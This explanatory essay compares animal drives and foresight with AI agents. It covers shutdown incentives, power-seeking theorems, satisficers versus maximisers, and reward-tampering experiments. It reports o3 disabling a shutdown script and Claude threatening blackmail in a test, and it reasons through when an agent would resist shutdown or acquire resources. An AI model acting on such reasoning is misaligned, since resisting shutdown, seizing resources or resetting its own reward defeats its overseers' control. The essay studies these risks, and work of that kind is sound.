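In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach. With eight reachable states, it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In a terminal state, where every action leads to the same place, it is log₂ 1 = 0. Each doubling of the number of reachable states adds one bit. As with money valued on a logarithmic scale, each additional state adds less than the one before, but there is no point at which more states stop adding value.

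Christov-Moore and colleagues call their agent homeostatic, but by this they mean that it keeps the likelihood of a terminal state as low as possible. A body at 37°C has nothing to gain from becoming warmer, but this goal doesn't bound the agent's behaviour, because the agent can always gain by reducing its risk of death further, for example from 1% to 0.5%.

An agent that has learned that some actions can't be undone should avoid gambles that could permanently close off its options. This restraint could prevent a reckless attack or an experiment that might destroy the agent's surroundings. But it gives an agent little reason to stop if it is gaining control gradually and cautiously.

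The argument for care is plausible where agents depend on one another. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation in which an agent tried to keep as many future paths open as possible and gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move around more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping the pet, but the experimenters had included the pet's states in the agent's representation. Yoshida and Man's agents shared food regularly only after the researchers made one agent's reward depend on the other's hunger. In both cases, the designers had built the other's condition into the agent's representation or reward.

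A robot that needs human technicians has a reason to keep them safe, but that reason weakens once other robots can do the repairs. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that restricting others for one's own gain is frequently a bad strategy in an open-ended world, so their argument does not rule out cases in which it works.

They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. They support neither reply with an experiment comparing mortal and non-mortal agents facing a shutdown, which a developer would need.

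### What could count as death for an AI agent

A lion dies once, and what it has learned is lost. An AI agent can stop in several ways, most of which leave its weights (the numbers that store what a neural network has learned) intact.

| Event | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| End of an episode | One attempt at a task | The policy, ready for another attempt |
| Shutdown | The running program | The weights and any memory saved to disk |
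| Retirement of a model | The developer's service to users | The weights, if the developer keeps them |
| Deletion of the weights | Future runs from that copy | Any copies stored elsewhere |
| Restoration from a backup | The version that was running | An earlier version, without any later memories |

Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that the end of an episode in ordinary reinforcement learning is usually only a reset. They call an agent "mortal" if it has terminal states from which no outside reset brings it back.

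Geoffrey Hinton drew a related distinction between immortal and mortal computation in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Ordinary digital computers are built so that the same weights work on any suitable machine. Hinton calls this kind of computation immortal because if one machine breaks, another can carry on with the same knowledge. He also considered hardware that learns by exploiting the physical quirks of its own circuits. It might use much less energy, but its weights would be of little use on another chip, so what it had learned would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation. Such a machine could still teach another one through examples, much as a person teaches a student.

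An agent on mortal hardware would have the same reason as an animal to protect its particular body. If an agent on digital hardware can expect to be restored after a failure, it may not need to protect any one body, and its horizon can also be longer. Suppose an agent survives each period with probability s, and its operators restore it after a failure with probability r. Its chance of continuing into the next period is then s + (1 − s)r. With s at 0.9 and r at 0.99, that chance is 0.999, so the horizon grows from ten periods to 1,000.

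Whether a restored copy counts as the same agent matters only if the goal refers to the agent's identity. If the goal is to keep 100 paperclips in a bin, any working copy can do that, so the agent may be indifferent to losing its current machine but still have a reason to make sure someone keeps a backup.

### Survival drives and unfinished goals

Natural selection gave animals fear, pain and other reactions that keep them alive, whatever else they are trying to do. An essay on the website Human Progress argues that AI systems need not have such reactions, and that people who expect them are projecting the habits of evolved creatures onto machines. A chess program is built to win, yet it doesn't resist when someone switches it off one move before checkmate. The essay makes an exception for AI systems that copy themselves and compete without human control, since natural selection could then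 favour those that are hardest to switch off.

A hamster runs from a shadow without considering its future. Developers do not have to build an equivalent reflex into AI agents, and this difference is in the agents' favour.

But self-preservation doesn't have to begin as a drive. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that it is useful for almost any goal, or, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The chess program is a weak counterexample because it considers only moves on the board and can't represent its own shutdown, whereas an agent that reads email and runs commands can.

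In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled the shutdown script and carried on. It did this much less often when the researchers instructed it to allow the shutdown, but it didn't always comply.

Human Progress interprets another well-known test as role-play. Claude, acting as an email assistant in a fictional company, discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. The essay argues that the scenario was full of cues for a blackmail story and that the model continued the story. That may well be right, and if so, we can infer little from the result about how the model behaves in ordinary work. The essay still grants that an agent which might slip into such a role shouldn't have unrestricted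 access to anyone's email or bank account.

Its proposed remedy is to give AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and always remain subject to new instructions. The effect of the first condition depends on whether scoring stops at shutdown. Suppose an agent has to keep 100 paperclips in a bin, loses one point per period because people keep taking some, and expects to run for ten more periods. If scoring stops at shutdown, the agent expects −10 from continuing and 0 from stopping, so it has a reason to seek shutdown. If scoring continues after shutdown, and an unattended bin would lose 100 points per period, the agent would lose 1,000 points over the same ten periods by stopping now. It then has a strong reason to stay on, although its goal is bounded and it has no interest in survival for its own sake.

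The essay also suggests a rule that sets the agent's reward to zero whenever it resists shutdown. With Pihlakas's squared-deviation formula, this rule would reward resistance, because zero is the highest score the formula allows. The penalty would have to be larger than anything the agent could lose by shutting down.

The motive to survive disappears once a bounded task is permanently finished. An agent that keeps a hospital's computers running never finishes its task, though its operators are less likely to want to switch it off.

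## Planning horizon: present needs and foreseen needs

An animal may have years left to live and still act only on what it wants today. A lion that has just eaten will be hungry again in a few days, but it shows no sign of preparing for this. If it could foresee next week's hunger, it would have a reason to keep hunting, even with the same stomach and the same set point. A lack of foresight may therefore explain why the lion stops hunting once it is full, and an AI agent that plans ahead would not share that limit.

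### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

In the late 1970s, Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler proposed that only humans can act for a need they don't yet feel. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, gives the usual version, that a non-human animal can't anticipate and act on a future event that concerns a need it doesn't currently have. If a chimpanzee is already hungry when it sets out on an hour's walk to a fruit tree, its behaviour is consistent with the hypothesis. Gathering fruit for tomorrow straight after a large meal might contradict it.

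Storing food for the winter doesn't refute the hypothesis either. National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* points out that migrating birds and hibernating bears may be responding to present signs of a change in season. To rule this out, an experiment has to create a future need for which the species has no inherited response. Such tests are based on the idea, explained by Thom and Clayton (2015) in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, that if an animal can imagine a future situation, its needs in that situation should affect what it does now.

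### Jays that store food for tomorrow

Caroline Raby and colleagues tested eight western scrub jays, which hide food and return for it later. Each bird spent three mornings in each of two rooms. One room always had breakfast, and the other had no food for the first two hours. The food was powdered, so the birds couldn't store it. On the sixth evening, the experimenters gave them whole items of food and let them into both rooms. *Time in mind*, a review of research on how humans and animals deal with time, reports that although the jays had already eaten, they hid an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

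The birds had only one chance to store food, so they couldn't have learned from earlier successes. In a second experiment, each room offered a different food at breakfast, and the jays stored in each room the food they hadn't found there. But Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays tend to put a food wherever they have seen little of it, which would spread their stores and protect the food from thieves. This simpler rule would produce the results of both experiments without any planning for the next day.

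*Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires to anticipate two distinct future needs* (Cheke and Clayton, 2011) relies on the fact that an animal that has eaten a lot of one food wants less of it but still wants others. Four jays could store peanuts and raisins in two boxes. Before returning each box, the experimenters fed the birds their fill of one of the two foods, a different one for each box. The jays came to store in each box the food they would want when that box was returned, even when they had just eaten plenty of that food. In *Clever Eurasian jays plan for the future* (2011), Cheke acknowledged that researchers can see what the birds do but not what they know.

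These jays stored and recovered food over several rounds, so they could have learned which choices worked. Correia and colleagues had found a similar result in scrub jays. In the first round, the scrub jays stored less of the food they were tired of. They switched to storing what they would want later only in the second and third rounds. A bird that recovers a food it wants may simply remember where it put that food and do the same next time.

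Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, designed an experiment to distinguish planning from the habit of spreading food. Over nine days, Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A bird might therefore find peanuts in the first room on days 1 and 7 but macadamias on day 4. A bird that spreads its food should store macadamias there, because it had found them there less often. A bird planning for its next visit, on day 10, should store peanuts, because the alternation meant the room would have macadamias that day.

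Neither prediction fitted the results. The six birds stored whichever food they individually preferred and didn't favour any room. A simpler version, with one food or none, also supported neither explanation. In the first experiment, one bird stored nothing and another stored a single item, so this is weak evidence against planning. The rotating schedule may also have been too hard for the birds to follow.

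*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that Canada jays did not repeat the scrub jays' success in Raby's test. The two species may differ, or the original result may be less reliable than it first appeared.

### Monkeys and apes

Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006) used thirst as the future need in *Anticipation of future events in squirrel monkeys (Saimiri sciureus) and rats*. They removed the water bottle from an animal that wasn't thirsty and let it choose between a small and a large amount of thirst-inducing food. According to The New York Times, the monkeys chose between one piece of date and four. A monkey's water returned after half an hour if it took one piece and after three hours if it took four.

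The monkeys learned to take one piece, and went back to taking four when the experimenters stopped withholding water. Rats kept choosing the larger amount in their version of the test. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that rhesus macaques also appear to fail this kind of test.

A monkey could have learned to take one date without imagining its later thirst. Over repeated trials, it might have come to associate four dates with a long, unpleasant wait and so avoided them. But the monkeys did change their behaviour before they were thirsty, and acting before a need arises would be enough to make an animal gather more than it currently wants.

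In 2006, Mulcahy and Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let the apes choose from suitable and unsuitable tools before the apes left the room. The apes often still had a suitable tool when they returned an hour later, and two kept one overnight. Thomas Suddendorf objected in a news story that the apes may have wanted the food throughout and had recently learned that the tool would get it. The experiment shows preparation for a later opportunity more clearly than preparation for a later need.

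Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, used shorter delays. A crow saw an apparatus containing food, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows could choose a tool for a specific future task, but they too might have wanted the food from the start. Suddendorf and his co-authors on the paper acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether animals plan for specific future situations.

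The jay and monkey experiments make it hard to maintain the strongest form of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, that no nonhuman animal can act for a need it doesn't currently feel. But the successful tests involved few animals, familiar rewards and delays of no more than a day or so. They give no reason to think that a jay can work towards a need it will have in ten years, or a need unlike any it has experienced.

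### How foresight changes what a sated animal does

Suppose an animal's energy is at its set point of 100 units. It uses 10 units a day, a meal supplies 10, and there will be no food for the next 90 days. If the animal considers only its present state, its drive is zero and it gains nothing by storing a meal. If it foresees the first three days of the shortage, it should store three meals, which will keep its energy at 100 instead of letting it fall to 90, 80 and then 70. If it foresees the whole shortage, it should store 90 meals, even though it isn't hungry and its set point hasn't changed.

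Natural selection can produce food storage without foresight. Hamsters hoard and honeybees store honey because those that did so in the past left more descendants. A short planning horizon therefore can't be what limits storage in these species, but it does limit the kinds of preparation they can make. A hamster's inherited hoarding prepares it only for food shortages, whereas a person can also prepare for a rise in rent and can use the same savings for both.

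An AI agent that plans is more like a person, because it can prepare for any problem it can predict, including problems that no previous system has faced. It also has no present hunger to compete with a future need. A formula that hardly discounts the future gives a shortage next month almost the same weight as one today.

Foresight leads to hoarding only if there are future needs to prepare for. An animal always gets hungry again, but an agent whose only task is permanently finished may have no such needs.

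### Why an agent may keep working after meeting its goal

An agent with a single task may still be unsure that it has finished. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), made this the basis of an argument about an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The goal is about the paperclips themselves, but the agent has only evidence about them.
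2. The evidence is never conclusive. A sensor may be faulty or the agent may have miscounted, so the probability of success stays below 100%.
3. Another count would raise that probability slightly.
4. Nothing in the goal counts against the time or material that another count uses.
5. A maximiser therefore counts again.
6. Once it has used up the easy checks, it can still gain from better sensors and more computing power, so it has a reason to acquire them.

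The gains from step 3 shrink quickly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has made too few, and each recount corrects nine in ten such errors. The chance of failure falls to 0.1% after one recount and 0.01% after two. All later recounts together can raise the chance of success by less than 0.01 percentage points. If the agent gains 1 for success and loses 0.00005 for each recount, it stops after three, because a fourth would add only 0.000009 to its expected gain from success.

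Step 4 is therefore essential, since even a very small penalty for counting can end it. The earlier calculation of how much protection is worth buying leads to the same conclusion. Bostrom's agent has no such penalty in its goal, so a gain of one in a billion is enough to keep it working.

Recounting with the same camera also can't reveal a fault in that camera. After a few counts, most of the remaining doubt comes from errors that every count shares. To reduce it, the agent needs a different instrument or an independent inspector, which is why it could move from harmless checking to acquiring resources (step 6).

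Step 3 can fail as well. Opening the bin might knock a paperclip out, and building a fortress around it might alarm people into shutting the agent down. If every further action is at least as likely to spoil the result as to secure it, even a maximiser does best to stop. This protection is weaker against an agent that people can't easily oppose.

Changing the target to a range doesn't solve the problem. An agent that has to make between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips has more room for error, but it can still doubt that the number is within the range. Bostrom also considered an agent that accepts a 95% probability of success. Such an agent may stop early, but the rule doesn't make it choose a modest plan, because taking over a country to guard the bin would also meet the 95% threshold. A designer would need another rule that prefers the smaller of two acceptable plans.

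Pihlakas also argues that whoever ordered the paperclips will probably take them away, so the bin doesn't have to stay full forever. If the task ends on delivery, the agent has no reason to guard the empty bin. It may still try to confirm the delivery, but an acknowledgement from the customer could be enough if the goal defines it as final.

### A dilemma for homeostatic agents

In a 2025 online discussion with a critic, a defender of homeostatic agents doubted that agents must become single-minded maximisers as they grow more capable. The defender preferred to deal with agents whose drives switch on and off. When thirsty, such an agent might turn on a partner who stands between it and water, but the partner could predict this. A maximiser might cooperate for decades and then turn on its partner for a tiny gain.

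The critic asked whether a homeostatic agent, when it acts, also tries to reduce the chance of going out of balance in future. If it does, the critic argued, it is really a maximiser, because it can always make its balance a little more secure. If it doesn't, it only corrects small deviations as they arise and is too short-sighted to be powerful.

The defender replied that a drive could look ahead and still switch off if it aimed to reduce a risk below a threshold, not to minimise it. For example, an agent might act when its chance of running out of water this year is 3%, and stop when it has cut the chance to 1%.

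This reply shows that guarding the future doesn't logically require maximising. But the amount of protection depends heavily on how the designer states the threshold. In the case calculated earlier, the risk starts at 10% per period, and b units of protection reduce it to 10%/(1 + b).

| What the agent accepts | Length of run | Units of protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 1% risk in each period | Any | 9 |
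| A 1% risk over the whole run | 10 periods | 99 |
| A 1% risk over the whole run | 10,000 periods | About 99,500 |

At a price of 0.01 per unit, the maximiser in that calculation bought about 315 units for a run of 10,000 periods. The agent with a threshold for the whole run needs over 300 times as many, because it has to reach its threshold whatever the price. An agent that aims only for "good enough" can therefore need more than a maximiser if its threshold is strict and the run is long.

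A threshold may also be impossible to reach. If two agents compete for the same water, each one's reserve increases the other's risk, and both may keep gathering because neither gets its risk below 1%.

The other half of the dilemma, that an agent which doesn't guard its own future must be weak, is less convincing. An agent can plan far ahead in a task without protecting its own ability to continue. For example, a program could design a bridge to last a hundred years without planning for its own electricity supply next week. The critic accepted that people could deliberately design an agent with powerful reasoning and short-sighted goals, but doubted that a crude process of selection or training would produce one.

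The defender and the critic disagreed about whether people are an example of bounded behaviour. The defender described a landlord who wants money to satisfy ordinary drives and would presumably stop renting out rooms once more money no longer helped satisfy them. The critic answered that people do pursue money, power and security without a clear limit, and that those who don't tend to accomplish little. Most people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey said they wanted a limited sum, which supports the defender. But the survey covers ordinary people's wishes, so it can't settle the critic's claim about the people who end up with the most influence.

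Another participant noted that the predictability the defender valued could also be a weakness, because an opponent who knows an agent's drives can work out how to manipulate them. Developers who want an agent for conflict may therefore prefer one that is harder to predict. The defender replied that opponents can also exploit a maximiser whose picture of the world is wrong, and that being a reliable trading partner is an advantage in itself.

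### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this debate mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They considered an agent that follows the best possible policy in a world with a finite number of states, each with a reward. They asked which actions would be best under most assignments of rewards to states.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where the agent must stay. The right door leads to a hall with three more rooms, and the agent can choose which one to stay in. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and the highest reward is on the right in 18 of them. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, it should go right in three quarters of these cases, because more of the rooms are there.

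Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can obtain starting from s, and γ is the discount factor. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front turns the total into an amount per step. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the left room has power 1/2, the average reward of one room, and the hall has power 3/4, the average of the highest reward among three rooms.

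Shutdown resembles the left door if an agent that has been switched off stays in one state for ever. An active agent can still reach many states, so the best policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, summarises the earlier result as showing that optimal policies tend to keep options open and stay alive.

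In the example, an agent with a very short horizon does not favour the side with more rooms. With γ close to 0, it barely counts anything beyond the next step, so it compares only the left room with the hall. If all the rewards are random, it goes right about half the time. As γ approaches 1, the reward in the hall stops mattering and the agent goes right about three-quarters of the time.

Some of the 2021 results hold for every discount factor, but they require the larger set of options to contain a matching copy of the smaller one, with the same timing. The results about where an agent finally settles apply to agents that hardly discount the future.

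Turner and Tadepalli then dropped the assumption that the agent chooses the best option. They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing a parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Their results cover any way of choosing that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes. The table shows how often an agent in front of the same two doors would go right under four different rules:

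| Rule for choosing a room | Average share of choices on the right |
|---|---|
| Take the highest reward | 75% |
| Accept any reward of 3 or more and pick at random among those rooms | 75% |
| Take the lowest reward | 75% |
| Always take the left room | 0% |

The satisficer in the second row is as likely to go right as the maximiser, so replacing a maximiser with a satisficer doesn't by itself remove the tendency. Even an agent that seeks the *worst* room has it. Only the last rule doesn't, because it ignores the rewards, so changing them can't affect which way the agent goes.

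Bounded goals do weaken the pull towards keeping options open in one respect, because an agent has less reason to do so when many states satisfy its goal. When one of the four rooms is best, a maximiser has to avoid the left room in 75% of the arrangements. If two rooms are equally good and the others are worse, it has to avoid the left room in only 50%, because the left room is one of the good ones in the other half. With three equally good rooms, the figure falls to 25%.

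### Objections to the theorems

"Most reward functions" means most of the ways to rearrange rewards among the states, rather than most of the goals that developers would choose or that training would produce. A developer who gives a high reward for being switched off creates an agent that seeks shutdown, however agents with the other arrangements would behave. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to learned policies only to the extent that they optimise the reward function used to train them, which a language model may not do.

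Power in the formula also means having useful options, which an agent can gain without leaving anyone worse off, for example by learning French. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines whether such theorems support the fear that artificial agents will acquire power and disempower humanity. That conclusion needs further premises about how much power agents can get and whether taking it from people is the best way to meet their goals.

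J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asked what an agent with randomly chosen desires would be inclined to do. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its existing desires, and towards choices that leave it more options later. He didn't find a general bias towards acquiring resources, and concluded that these biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. The first bias does fit the certainty argument, since an agent that dislikes leaving things to chance has a reason to count again.

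Gallow also distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for most goals from the claim that capable agents will pursue it. The second doesn't follow from the first if an agent can do its job more easily without the extra power. Someone who wants a cup of tea could get it more reliably by controlling the world's tea supply, but walking to the kitchen is much easier.

In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but argues that it may not predict much, because people often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a large fortune and a scientific discovery open up different possibilities. The idea is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. This is consistent with the weak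 point in step 3 of Bostrom's argument, because such an agent has little reason to fear that its precautions will provoke people into stopping it.

### How far ahead current AI agents plan

There is no standard measure of how far ahead an AI agent plans, but language models can do some planning within a piece of text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, it often represented a possible rhyme for the end of a line before it began writing that line. Suppressing this representation changed the line, so the model was planning, though only a few words ahead.

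A model can also write a ten-year plan in a few seconds, because its training text contains many such plans. But being able to describe the distant future doesn't show that needs ten years away affect what the model does when nobody has asked about them.

The research organisation METR publishes "time horizons" for AI agents, which are easy to confuse with planning horizons but measure the length of tasks that agents can complete. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above that level. In January, METR's figure for GPT-5,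 released in August 2025, was 214 minutes.

The hours in these figures are hours of human work. An agent might finish a 16-hour task in 40 minutes, and could do so without looking far ahead. To repair a large program, for example, it could run the program, fix the first error reported and run it again, planning only one step ahead each time. Another agent could fail a one-hour task but spend its first five minutes saving money for next year. The first agent would have a longer METR time horizon than the second, but a shorter planning horizon.

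Long tasks make some planning useful, because an agent that uses up its budget on the first part can't finish the rest. METR's figures are therefore indirect evidence that agents can sustain work on a task, but they don't measure whether an agent prepares for needs outside that task.

A version of Raby's experiment could test that more directly. An agent might do a series of jobs, some on a computer with plenty of storage and others on a computer with almost none. It would have a record of earlier jobs but no instruction to prepare for later ones. During a job with plenty of storage, the experimenters would offer the agent extra space it could keep for later. An agent that considered only the current job would have no use for the extra space. If the agent took it mainly when the next job was due to have little storage, it would be acting for a need it didn't yet have. The experimenters would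 have to make the offer only once, as Raby did with the jays, so that the agent couldn't repeat a choice that had worked before.

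## Self-modification and access to the reward signal

A hungry jay can eat or look for food, but it can't directly switch off or adjust its hunger, so its hunger stays roughly in line with its need for food. Researchers have given laboratory animals direct access to their reward systems, and people have found drugs that alter appetite. An AI agent may have more access than either, because it consists of files that it might be able to edit. It could use that access to satisfy its goal without doing the work the goal was meant to produce, or to remove whatever keeps its efforts within bounds.

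### Rats that could stimulate their own brains

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work for an electric current to certain parts of their brains. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) traces the discovery to a surgical mistake. Olds was new to the operation and placed his first electrode much further forward in a rat's brain than he intended. He put the rat on a table top and sometimes switched on the current when it was in a particular corner. The rat kept going back to that corner, and when Olds chose a different spot, it went there instead. He and Milner then tested rats in a box where pressing a bar delivered the current, and the rats learned to press it.

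In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats a short session each day in which one bar delivered food and another delivered brain stimulation. Some rats spent so much of the session on stimulation that they starved.

This result depended partly on the short session. Valenstein and Beer had found in 1964 that rats with stimulation and food available around the clock pressed the bar a great deal but still ate enough. So access to the reward system doesn't always destroy an animal's regulation of its needs, but it can when the animal has to choose between stimulation and food.

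Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus seems to reward a rat without making it feel full. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that began eating when experimenters stimulated this region also pressed a bar at a high rate to stimulate it. Going without food often made the rats press much more. Food normally produces a satiety signal that makes the next meal less attractive, but a burst of current has no comparable effect on the next burst.

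### People who change their own appetite

After a meal, the gut releases GLP-1, a hormone that reduces appetite. The body breaks it down within minutes, but drugs such as semaglutide mimic it and last for days. Wilding and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who took semaglutide weekly for 68 weeks and received advice on diet and exercise lost an average of 14.9% of their weight, compared with 2.4% for those given a placebo and the same advice. A follow-up found that participants regained about two-thirds of the lost weight in the year after stopping treatment.

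Semaglutide fits the definition of wireheading because it supplies no energy but acts on the signal that a need has been met. But someone with obesity already has plenty of stored energy, and the drug brings their appetite closer to what their body needs, so they are using access to their own appetite to strengthen the limit on how much they eat.

People also weaken their limits. Some take stimulants to keep working when tiredness would have stopped them, and others take opioids for pleasure, sometimes neglecting food, work and family. A person who considers their health before taking a drug may choose very differently from one who considers only how they will feel afterwards. The same difference is decisive in the mathematics of self-modifying agents.

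### A homeostatic agent with a reset button

A homeostatic reward might seem safe from wireheading because an agent can collect only so much of it. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, using a simulated agent in a small grid. In the main task, DoorKey-8x8, the agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and less the longer it took.

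The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open or close doors. Each need began at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, grew a little at every step and fell when the agent did the corresponding thing. The drive D was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, the reward for a step was the reduction in the drive.

Without discounting, such rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final one, because the values in between cancel. The final drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75. Letting the needs build up first doesn't raise this maximum. If the drive rises from 0.75 to 1, the agent loses 0.25, and relieving the drive completely then earns 1, so the total is still 0.75. Metoyer proved that the cap also holds when the agent discounts the future.

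Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. The first use at the start of an episode gave a reward of 0.75, but a second use straight afterwards would give almost none because the needs would have hardly grown. A rat with an electrode has no such limit, since the current can reward it repeatedly.

The best policy was to press the button once or twice and also solve the task. Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of the grid. On every layout, an agent could get a discounted score of at least 1.46 by pressing the button and reaching the goal, but no more than 0.75 if it never reached the goal, however often it pressed.

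The agents learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to a policy to favour actions that turned out better than expected. Metoyer trained 80 agents with the button and 80 without it, using the same set of random starting conditions for both groups. Of the agents without the button, 71 learned to solve the task, compared with 2 of those with it. In a second task, where the agent had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, all 20 agents without the button succeeded and all 20 with it failed.

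The agents that failed didn't press the button compulsively. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14% of steps, and in two of the four training set-ups for the main task the agents pressed it less often than that. Their other choices were also close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%. Their needs stayed low, and the agents collected more than 90% of the 0.75 available.

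Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. Even an agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which is enough to keep the needs low, so it gets nearly all the available relief before it has learned anything. The button's small rewards keep arriving, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare, so the algorithm may learn mostly from the button. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, usually early in training, but few showed any sign of learning to reach it again.

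Charging for each press solved the problem. The table shows results for the main task under one of the training set-ups.

| Price per press | Agents that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | – |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, an agent pressing at random would lose about 9 points per episode and gain at most 0.75, so training strongly favoured pressing less. At 0.01, agents that pressed about 27 times per episode lost only 0.27 points and could still keep their needs low. Before the experiment, Metoyer predicted that only about 3 of 20 agents would succeed with a penalty of 0.1, so the complete recovery was a surprise. But a designer can penalise tampering only if they know which actions count as tampering.

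In the same set-up, 11 of 20 agents succeeded when they had no needs and were rewarded only for reaching the goal. Adding the needs raised the number to 20, and adding the button as well cut it to 1. So a homeostatic signal that helps an agent learn can be worse than no signal once the agent can reset it.

A need can also distract an agent that has no button. When Metoyer made the needs grow quickly in the main task, some agents kept picking up the key and dropping it, which relieved one need while the other two stayed high. At one of the faster growth rates, 18 of 20 agents did this, even though it lowered their total reward. In the second task, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but nearly all of them stopped.

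The cap limited how much reward an agent could get by repeating the same actions. In a comparison with no cap, where each pick-up or door change earned a fixed bonus, all 20 agents exploited the bonus, picking up the key about 297 times per episode.

The experiment shows that an agent with a bounded reward can leave its task undone even when the reward gives it no good reason to. The main limitation is that the agents failed to learn the best policy, so the results don't show that a capable planner with a homeostatic goal would prefer the button to its task. Such a planner should press the button and then do the task. The results also come from two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, mostly with the same settings. The button was always available, and different settings might have made the agents explore more effectively.

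### Armstrong's argument that satisficers become maximisers

An agent that leaves its reward alone might still remove the restraint that makes it stop. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, has argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could easily turn into a maximiser. In outline:

1. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected result reaches its target. With a target of 9 paperclips, for example, it is content with a 90% chance of having made ten.
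2. A maximiser with the same measure of success never expects a worse result than a satisficer, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser.
3. If a satisficer could reach its target by some complicated plan, it could also become a maximiser and leave the maximiser to find that plan or a better one.
4. For an agent that can edit its own code, rewriting itself may be easier than working out the plan.
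5. So, without a rule against it, a satisficer may become a maximiser and be just as dangerous.

This shows only that a satisficer would find the change acceptable, not that it would prefer to change. If it already expects to reach its target, staying as it is would be equally acceptable, and its choice could depend on the order in which it considers its options.

One reader of Armstrong's argument devised a case where a satisficer falls short of its target if it remains a satisficer. The agent has a target of 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down, it gets 10. A satisficer that wins will take the 9, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser will hold out for 10, so it expects an average of 9. The satisficer can therefore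 reach its target by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

But the agent doesn't have to go that far. It could get the same average by adopting a rule to refuse the first offer, then drop the rule after the show. The example proves that a satisficer sometimes needs to change itself, but not that it has to give up its restraint in general.

Readers also disputed Armstrong's definition. His satisficer applies its target of 9 to the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips, which averages 10. Many people would expect a satisficer to count any number above 9 as 9. The gamble would then be worth almost nothing, and the agent would make 9 paperclips instead. Armstrong classifies such an agent as a maximiser with a bounded goal, and thinks it might count its paperclips obsessively.

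Others defined a satisficer by how it searches, as an agent that takes the first adequate option it finds, or as one that counts the effort of thinking when it compares options. An agent that counts this effort has a reason not to become a maximiser if maximising takes more thought. That reason holds only if the agent would still have to count the effort after the change.

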